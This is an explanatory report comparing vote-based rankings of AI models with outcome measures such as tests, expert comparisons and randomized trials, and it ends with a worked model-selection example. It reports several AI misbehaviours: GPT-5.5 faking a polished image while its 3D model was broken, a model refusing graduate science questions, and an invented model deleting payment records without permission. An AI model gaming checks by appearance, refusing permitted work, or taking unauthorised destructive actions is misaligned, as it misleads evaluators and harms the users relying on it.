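People use chat battles and Agent Mode for different work, and agent sessions can grow very long. At the launch of the agent ranking, Arena (2026) reported that the model read at least 128,000 tokens in the final turn of about 32% of recent sessions.

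Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) ranks much higher in coding than in chat. Arena (2026) placed it eighth on the overall chat ranking, 25 points behind Carbon, which means Carbon is predicted to win 54% of the votes between them. On the Coding Index, Fable is first, 196 points ahead of Carbon. Its median cost was $0.24 for a chat task and $33.11 for a coding task, so chat voters see almost none of the kind of work that earned its coding rank.

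Chat questions may also be too easy to separate strong models. MiMo-V2.6-Pro and GPT-6 Astra (Max) are 2 points apart in the software votes, but in Arena's agent ranking from around late October, GPT-6 Astra had a net improvement of 15.15% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 3.74%. That ranking covers all agent work, so some of the gap could come from tasks other than programming.

The vote ranking and the Coding Index aren't fully independent, because most of the index's signals also reflect users' reactions. So a high correlation between them wouldn't prove that votes predict whether the code works.

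### Votes and correctness for the same runs

A more informative comparison would have people vote for one of two agents and also judge whether each completed the task. *Computer Agent Arena*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, did this for agents that work from screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard.

A user chooses a Windows or Ubuntu desktop in the cloud, starts from one of more than 600 set-ups or their own files and websites, and types a task, such as posting a CV to a Slack channel. Two anonymous agents attempt the task at the same time on identical machines. The user then watches both recordings, marks each run as correct or incorrect, and votes for the better agent or a tie. The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after filtering, from 1,058 users, 821 of them paid.

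The votes covered 12 agents. The table shows five of them, with their order on three fixed task sets. OSWorld tests desktop work, and WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web test web browsing.

| Agent | Vote score | Runs marked correct | Order on OSWorld | Order on WebVoyager | Order on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,167 | 52.0% | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,140 | 52.3% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
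| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1,092 | 49.9% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 1,064 | 37.4% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,023 | 35.8% | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Across all 12 agents, the rank correlation between vote scores and correctness is 0.96. The correlation between the votes and the fixed task sets is 0.9 for OSWorld, 0.4 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.2 for WebVoyager. These task-set comparisons cover only four or five agents, and the OSWorld order differs from the vote order by a single swap, so *Computer Agent Arena* overstates the reversals when it calls them striking.

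Better evidence comes from CoAct-1, an agent that can write code and call software tools as well as click. Its reported success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, was 60.1%, but users marked only 41.8% of its runs correct. It did well on technical tasks, but on everyday ones it often used code when clicking would have worked better.

*Computer Agent Arena* attributes the differences from rankings on fixed task sets partly to users bringing different tasks. Their instructions averaged about 17 words and were often vague, and many had no single right answer. When the researchers split 1,000 user tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on those that did.

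The other explanation is that users also judge how an agent works. In 100 cases that the researchers studied closely, users sometimes preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request, made progress or tried to correct itself. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. When both runs were correct, users showed no consistent preference for the faster or shorter one.

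The correlation of 0.96 suggests that the first explanation matters more for the ranking, since votes and outcomes put the agents in nearly the same order when the tasks and judges were the same. But each user gave both judgements after watching the same recordings, so one overall impression could have shaped both. Three other people relabelled 100 runs, and their agreement was 0.78 for correctness and 0.72 for preference, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This makes individual whim an unlikely explanation, though the relabellers could all have missed the same problems, such as some of CoAct-1's tool errors, which didn't show in the recordings.

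*BrowserArena* (2025), a vote ranking of web-browsing agents, also had new people judge 25 of its comparisons. They disagreed mainly over when to call a tie. When the researchers removed ties, the majority of the new judges always agreed with the original user. The judges spent an average of 57 seconds on each comparison, which is enough time to notice that an agent abandoned a booking but not to check a payment system.

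### Votes on data analysis

Reports are harder to check than bookings because a neat chart can rest on bad statistics. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how people choose between two reports. Users upload their own data with a question, and two models analyse it in the same harness, each producing a report, code and files. The user chooses one of the two models to be compared, but the platform hides which side that model is on until after the vote.

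Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first with 1,858 points, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,725 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 1,640. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was 73 to 196 points, so its first place is secure for these users and tasks.

Voters gave reasons in 1,751 comparisons. They said the winner was more complete in 61% of these, said it was more accurate in 48%, and mentioned speed in only 11%. Sun and colleagues also measured nine features of each analysis and added them to a Bradley–Terry fit that controlled for differences between the models. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature changed the odds of winning, with the other eight held equal.

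| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | +68% | +36% to +114% |
| Longer running time | +59% | +29% to +99% |
| More tables | +58% | +34% to +91% |
| More files | +24% | +1% to +57% |

If two models are otherwise evenly matched, 68% higher odds give one a 63% chance of winning. The results for words, pages, tokens, tool calls and model turns were consistent with no effect, so people didn't simply reward bulk. Longer runs may have won because the models did more checking, or because harder work produced better-looking reports. *DSArena* has no independent measure of correctness that could tell these explanations apart.

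Its ranking does resemble Arena's agent ranking of 13 August, which is based on outcomes. Five models appear in both, though at different reasoning settings. Among these five, Claude Opus 5 is first, GPT-5.6 Sol second and GPT-5.6 Luna last in both rankings. The only difference is that Claude Sonnet 5 ranks above Claude Opus 4.8 in the votes and below it on outcomes, so the rank correlation is 0.9. Votes on an agent's finished work may predict outcomes better than votes on chat answers do, but a comparison of five loosely matched models isn't enough to establish this.

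#### Where AI judges differed from people

Sun and colleagues also had three language models judge 500 of the comparisons, and each model's choices matched the human votes 66–67% of the time. That may be about as often as two people would agree. The study doesn't report that rate, but Search Arena's experts matched its users only 68% of the time.

The rankings differed more than this might suggest. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. People and the judges also differed consistently in what they preferred, which random disagreement would not produce. People chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the judges, and favoured longer reports more strongly. The judges more strongly favoured analyses with more tool calls and files, and they stressed validation and whether the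 statistics supported the conclusions in their explanations.

In 37 comparisons, all three judges thought that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the report the judges considered more correct in 15 of them (41%), while the judges chose it in 68–78%. The judges' advantage is partly built into the comparison, because they had decided which report was more correct. With so few cases, the 41% is also consistent with random choice, so the result doesn't establish that better figures misled people. A statistician would have to check the 37 pairs to find out who was right.

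### Clinicians as voters

If untrained voters overvalue presentation, one remedy is to ask experts. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks chat models using votes from clinicians only. The site verifies American users through a professional network or their national provider number. By November 2025, 357 users had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models, and the median clinician took 55 seconds per comparison.

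Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ranked first, although its lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance. GPT-4o ranked well above o1, which OpenAI had built for harder reasoning. Only about a third of the questions asked for the kind of medical facts that exam-style benchmarks test. The others were mostly about treatment, diagnosis, paperwork or explaining things to patients, so a model's exam score would be a poor guide to much of what these clinicians wanted.

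Clinicians explained 153 of their votes, citing depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in about a fifth. Responses with bold text tended to win, and those with lists tended to lose. After controlling for style, the scores were still highly correlated with the originals (0.96), but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third.

The explanations don't prove that clinicians cared more about detail than accuracy, because a doctor has no reason to mention accuracy if both answers are correct. Some comments also show expertise that an ordinary voter would lack, such as spotting that a model had misidentified a structure in a brain tissue sample. Wu and colleagues warn that voters may favour answers that are persuasive but wrong. Expert voters reduce that risk, but their votes are still preferences rather than outcomes, because nobody followed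 up whether the preferred answers were right or helped a patient.

### Comparing finished work with a professional's

Some evaluations combine the two methods by having qualified people compare an agent's finished work with a professional's. The comparison is a kind of vote, but because the agent's work is always compared with a professional's, the result also indicates whether the work is good enough to use.

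OpenAI's GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes its tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied their own results, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared each result with a model's without knowing which was which. In the first published scores, graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in about 48% of cases. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

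In GDPval, two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with a human 66% of the time. The 66–67% agreement of *DSArena*'s AI judges looks better beside these figures, because even professionals often disagree about finished work.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also used an AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and computed Elo ratings from the results. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, GPT-5.2 scored 1,428 and GLM-4.7 scored 1,185, which implies that the judge would prefer GPT-5.2's answer about four times in five. The ratings don't measure how often a client would accept either model's work.

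The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in 2025, consists of 240 freelance projects, including design, architecture and video work, with the original brief and the files the freelancer delivered. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the first results passed on 2.5% of projects. Current models are much stronger than those first tested in either study, so the early scores are mainly useful for comparing the two studies' designs.

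The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, but two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time, almost always on rejections. When passes are this rare, a study should report how often a second evaluator confirms a pass.

Both studies used qualified people and real work, and they appeared within weeks of each other, but the best score was 48% in one and 2.5% on the freelance projects in the other. The freelance projects were usually longer, and many required complicated visual files. Outcome scores therefore depend on which tasks are chosen as much as vote scores depend on who votes.

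### When the two rankings disagree

When the two rankings differ, the outcome ranking is often the right one to trust, since finishing the job seems more objective than pleasing a reader. If B passes a sound test of the payment fix and A fails it, A's fix doesn't work, however many people voted for its explanation. But the outcome ranking can mislead in at least three ways.

Vote and outcome rankings may differ because the grader is wrong. Suppose A correctly repairs 70% of a set of bugs and B repairs 60%, but the tests reject a quarter of A's correct repairs because A uses unexpected function names. A's score falls to 52.5%, below B's. People who read the repairs might well prefer A, and they would be right. Audits of SWE-bench Verified found tests with this kind of fault.

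The two rankings may differ because they cover different mixes of tasks. Suppose A completes 80% of coding tasks and 50% of research tasks, while B completes 70% and 60%. If 70% of the voters' tasks are coding and their votes depend only on success, A ranks first, because it would complete 71% of their tasks and B 67%. If only 30% of the live sessions are coding, B leads on outcomes by 63% to 59%. Each ranking is correct for its own users. Reweighting both to the team's mix of work would remove the reversal.

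Outcome measures may also miss part of the quality of the work. Two repairs can pass the same tests even though one is much easier to maintain, and two supplier reports can contain the same correct facts even though only one helps the reader decide. *CoArena* points out that in open-ended computer work, whether a result is acceptable often depends on the person who asked for it. In those cases, that person's vote is direct evidence about the outcome.

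The team can find out which explanation applies by collecting votes and test results on the same finished work. Suppose A and B each attempt the same 800 tasks. Tests grade every attempt, and for each task an engineer who doesn't know the grades or the models' names picks the better attempt.

| Test results | Tasks | Engineer prefers A | Engineer prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 440 | 300 | 140 |
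| Only A passes | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Only B passes | 120 | 24 | 96 |
| Both fail | 160 | 88 | 72 |
| All tasks | 800 | 480 | 320 |

B passes 70% of the tests and A passes 65%, but A wins 60% of the votes. Neither lead is likely to be due to chance. When only one model passed, the engineers voted for it in 164 of 200 cases, so they generally noticed when something didn't work. Most of A's lead in the votes comes from tasks both models completed.

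The team should examine the 36 cases where the engineers preferred the work that failed. If most of those repairs are correct, the tests need fixing, and B's lead may disappear. If most are broken, the engineers missed faults, and the team should keep the tests as a minimum standard. The team should also ask why the engineers preferred A's work when both models passed, because code that is easier to maintain would be a good reason to choose A despite its lower pass rate, while a more attractive summary would not.

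## Choosing a method for each type of task

An engineer can tell within a minute which of two emails reads better, but can't tell that quickly which of two payment fixes will still be working next month. A company that uses AI for both will probably need more than one way to rank models. The choice of method depends mostly on the answers to five questions about the task.

### Five questions

1. Can the user judge the result on sight? If so, pairwise votes are good evidence. If not, someone else has to check the work.
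2. Can a program check it? If so, a fixed task set is easy to repeat and gives every model the same work.
3. Does the result show within the session? If not, the organiser has to go back later and look.
4. Can two systems do the same job side by side? If so, the comparison needs less data. If not, the organiser should assign each session to a model at random.
5. Is the failure that matters rare or severe? If so, averages over ordinary work will miss it or hide it, and the models need a separate test that tries to provoke it.

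The first two questions determine who judges the work, the third determines when, and the fourth determines how to compare the models. The fifth can rule out a model that does well on everything else.

People tend to overestimate how well users can judge the quality of finished work. A team can test this by having users judge 50 finished pieces and then having someone check the same pieces thoroughly. If users approve 40, votes are adequate if the check finds serious faults in two of those, but not if it finds them in twelve.

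The choice of method depends partly on the effort involved. Arena recommends its chat modes, where two models can answer at once, for single-step work such as a quick search, and Agent Mode for jobs such as building a website. Users can still compare two agents on a longer job if each agent works on its own copy of the files and nobody has to steer them.

| Type of work | Deciding answer | Start with | What does poorly, and why |
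|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and conversation | The user can judge it on sight | Votes from the intended readers | Fixed tasks, because there is no answer key |
| Factual questions | A program or a source can check it | Questions with known answers | Votes, because voters overlook small errors and rarely open the sources |
| Web pages and images | The user can judge the look, but not always the workings | Votes after using the page or opening the file, plus automatic checks | Votes on screenshots, because broken parts don't show |
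| Code in an existing project | A program can check most of it | Hidden tests, then review by the project's engineers | Votes on the agent's summary, because it can hide broken code |
| Research reports | Neither the user nor a program can fully check it | A check of claims and sources, then votes from the intended readers | Votes alone, because neat charts can hide weak analysis |
| Long agent jobs | Two systems can't easily share the job | Live sessions with random assignment | Votes, because one person would have to supervise two long jobs |
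| Expert work in medicine or law | Only a specialist can judge it | Blind comparison with a professional's work | Votes from the public, because persuasive errors get through |
| Work whose value appears weeks later | The result doesn't show in the session | Random assignment and a check on a fixed date | Approval buttons, because users click before the outcome exists |
| Actions that cannot be undone | The failure is severe | Tests in a sandbox that try to provoke it | Average scores, because good work elsewhere hides the failure |

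Many jobs fit more than one row. For example, when an agent spends hours writing a legal report, a specialist needs to judge the report, and comparing models requires either random assignment or separate copies of the files.

### Cases where appearances mislead

Votes seem ideal for visual work only when the picture is everything the client ordered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows several models' attempts at redesigning a bathroom from a scanned floor plan. GPT-5.5 faked a good-looking picture of the room with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. People voting on the pictures would have rewarded the fake without seeing the 3D file, where the problem was obvious.

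Web pages also vary a lot. Arena split its web development ranking by type of task in May 2026, after studying more than 250,000 prompts, because the overall ranking hid important differences between models. A shop that needs a checkout page should therefore look for a ranking on that kind of page, then test whether the buttons on the resulting page work.

OpenAI's reviewers and METR's maintainers found that a project's tests can reject good fixes and pass bad ones. OpenAI says the overly strict tests arise because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than to define what every correct solution must do. A team can use tests to discard obvious failures, but its engineers should review a sample of both passing and failing fixes before they trust the pass rate.

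Research reports are difficult to evaluate because a quick check can also be unreliable. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a 2026 study of research papers produced by AI agents, concludes that its automated reviewer can't be trusted on its own. The study also used a review that considered the artifacts behind each paper, which revealed three kinds of failure. For a supplier report, the equivalent is to open the cited price lists and repeat the calculations, after which readers can vote on clarity.

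In specialist fields, a model may also refuse to answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered Claude Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%, and its rank from second to 94th. Its overall score in the same tests fell far less, so a general ranking would be little help to a laboratory whose questions trigger the safeguards. Later versions may behave differently, which a specialist buyer can check by sending a few dozen of its own questions.

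For actions that can't be undone, the main design choice is whether to test the model alone or the whole product. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with other frontier models on computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, running them all in one generic harness without the extra protections its products normally add. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra caused the fewest misaligned outcomes and did even better with the protections on. A buyer should therefore repeat the test with the protections it will use, since those may matter more than the choice of model.

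### Outcomes that arrive later

When value appears only after weeks, the organiser still assigns models at random but must wait the same amount of time before scoring each result. If a tenth of the working fixes break each week, 81% still work after two weeks and 53% after six. Counting only the fixes that work today would then make a model that joined the trial four weeks late look 28 points better than an equally good one that was there from the start.

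Later checks should also cover people who weren't in the session. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes Faros AI's records of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 the gains for individual developers had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a proposed set of code changes) had grown several times faster than the gains. The teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes could explain some of the growth. Still, the records suggest that AI creates extra work for others that the person working with the agent may never see. A trial can include this work by adding reviewers' time to the outcome.

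When an outcome takes two weeks to measure, a team can decide sooner by using an earlier signal that has predicted the outcome well in the past. For example, if 90% of the code fixes that reviewers merge unchanged are still in place two weeks later, compared with 50% of those they merge after corrections, the team could make a provisional choice from the reviews. It should keep checking the later outcome for some of the work, because a new model might write fixes that please reviewers but later break.

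### A trial of work that users misjudged

Even experienced people can be wrong about how much an AI system has helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

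Each developer listed real work, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each item would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that item. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none; otherwise, they could not use generative AI. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The developers usually recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including any changes they made after a colleague's review.

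The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The quantity of interest was

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1.

A negative S means AI saves time. The developers forecast an S of −24%, and after the trial they believed it had been −20%. The measured figure was +19%. So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developers thought it had taken 80. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

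The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so Becker and colleagues used them to adjust for difficulty. By chance, the AI tasks were slightly harder, and without the adjustment the measured slowdown would have been 34%.

A different outcome measure might have reversed the result. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast, so a trial that counted lines would have shown a large gain. Developers' approval might also have been misleading, since some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of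 the AI's suggestions.

The trial had only sixteen developers, who reported their own times, knew when they were using AI, and knew their code unusually well. Becker and colleagues said their results were compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. The slowdown is poor evidence about current models, which are far more capable than those of early 2025. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates of AI's effect and the measured effect is more useful, because better models don't automatically make people better at estimating how long they would have taken without AI.

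#### The second experiment

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to update the figure with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable. The table uses the estimates METR (2026) gave in that update.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
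|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, including one who avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

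Random assignment can't correct for the tasks that developers hold back, because it applies only to the tasks they submit. If AI saves 18 hours on every task held back and nothing on the rest, a perfectly run trial will show no effect. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

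METR considered several remedies, including shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. Assigning developers this way would stop them from choosing tasks with task-by-task random assignment in mind, but it might deter even more of them from joining. METR also investigated whether 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code could provide an upper bound on the gain from using AI.

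METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot that randomly assigned participants Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI and worked on the same task, participants had no reason to hold tasks back. However, the pilot covered only one task, and it measured the gain from a better model, not the gain from having AI at all.

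### What a group without AI can answer

Suppose a small payment fix takes a senior engineer 50 minutes with model A, 55 with B, 60 with C and 45 alone. A sound ranking of the models by speed puts A first, but it doesn't show that the engineer is faster without any of them. Zhang distinguishes between deciding whether to switch a component on and deciding whether to replace one component with another. Arena's agent scores help only with the replacement decision.

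A comparison group that works without AI is worth including when the team would seriously consider not using AI for some of its work. This takes a lot of extra time, and more as models improve, because someone has to spend a day on what an agent could do in minutes. The estimate may also be imprecise. METR's 246 tasks gave a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide, and halving that width would take roughly a thousand tasks.

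Even a precise answer about time may overstate the benefit, because people with AI take on different work. With AI, an engineer might spend an hour building a dashboard that would have taken three days by hand. If nobody would have built it without AI, counting three days saved exaggerates its value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was three times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question's wording. Self-reports like these proved unreliable in the first trial, so the gap between speed and value is more informative than either figure. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because knowing about that trial made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect.

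A third question is whether the work is good enough to use, which evaluators can test against a fixed standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them led its general index of ability. A ranking of the six would not have shown this, because it would still have put one model first. But a draft that falls short of the standard may still save time if someone can quickly correct it, so this test doesn't replace a comparison with a group working without AI.

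### The team's decision

The team choosing among A, B and C begins with public figures, all invented here.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from chat votes | 1,510 | 1,495 | 1,470 |
| Effect on Task Completion in live sessions | +9 | +12 | +5 |
| Cost per task | $1.80 | $4.00 | $0.20 |

Voters prefer A, live users finish more tasks with B, and C is by far the cheapest. A's lead in votes matters little for this choice because A would win only 52% of chat votes against B, and chat votes don't test a payment fix.

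A team can combine live outcomes and prices by putting a dollar value on failures. If each failed task takes $60 of an engineer's time, an extra percentage point of completion is worth 60 cents per task. B's three-point lead over A is therefore worth $1.80, but B costs $2.20 more. A's four-point lead over C is worth $2.40, and A costs $1.60 more. Overall, A is cheaper than B by 40 cents a task and cheaper than C by 80 cents. Differences this small could easily disappear on the team's own tasks, so the public figures justify shortlisting all three systems but not choosing among them.

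The five questions lead to different plans for the team's two kinds of work. Tests can check most of a payment fix, but the final result appears later, and the agent could seriously damage the payment records. Someone has to check the facts in a supplier report, and the person who ordered it can judge whether it helps. Both take long enough that the team prefers random assignment to running two agents at once.

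The team first addresses the severe failure, which is deleting records without permission. It gives each model 200 tasks designed to provoke such deletions on a copy of the payment database. B deletes records without permission four times, and A and C never do. The team then changes its harness so that an engineer has to approve every deletion, and B makes no unapproved deletions in another 200 tasks. The true rate on such tasks could still be as high as 1.5%, so the team also keeps backups.

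The team then tests the models in ordinary work. For 15 working days, the software randomly assigns 100 new sessions a day to the models, and the team scores the first task in each session. That gives 500 tasks per model, 300 coding and 200 research, though real numbers would vary a little. A task succeeds if the result is still in use two weeks later. The costs below include the model's price and $60 for each failure.

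| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding results still in use | 198 of 300 (66%) | 234 of 300 (78%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Research results still in use | 150 of 200 (75%) | 134 of 200 (67%) | 146 of 200 (73%) |
| Full cost per coding task | $22.20 | $17.20 | $24.20 |
| Full cost per research task | $16.80 | $23.80 | $16.40 |

For coding, B is the best choice. It leads A by 12 points, with an interval from about 5 to 19, and stays cheapest as long as a failure costs more than about $21. For research, chance could explain all the differences between the models. C has the lowest estimated cost but could be as much as 11 points worse than A, so the team should keep checking its reports.

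If the team had to adopt a single model, the best choice would depend on how much of its work was coding. At these rates, C costs least if coding makes up less than 17% of the tasks, A costs least between 17% and 58%, and B costs least above that. The team's share is 60%, just inside B's range. A similar company that did slightly more research, bringing its coding share below 58%, would be right to choose A.

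The team could use different systems for different tasks. Using B for coding and C for research would cost about $16.90 per task, compared with $19.80 for B alone, though some of that saving is probably due to chance. Commercial products called routers make this choice automatically for each request. Arena promotes one called Max to its own users and says it matches leading models on agent work at 37% lower cost.

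Before choosing B for coding, the team should compare it with C on an equal budget. One attempt by B costs as much as 20 by C, and Zhang points out that comparing two systems on the same budget can give a different result from comparing them without equalizing their budgets. On old bugs with reliable tests, the team could let C try several times and keep the first fix that passes. If this raises C's success rate from 60% to 80%, C is the better buy for such bugs.

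The trial cost about $3,000 in model fees, mostly for work the team needed anyway. It still can't show whether B helps the two senior engineers who wrote the payment code, and who resemble the developers in METR's first trial. To find out, they could toss a coin before each small fix to decide whether to use B, and record their time. At five fixes a week each, they would need almost six months to match METR's 246 tasks, and by then the team would probably be using a different model. A few weeks of data could reveal only a very large effect, so the test is worth running only if the two engineers already suspect they work faster without B.
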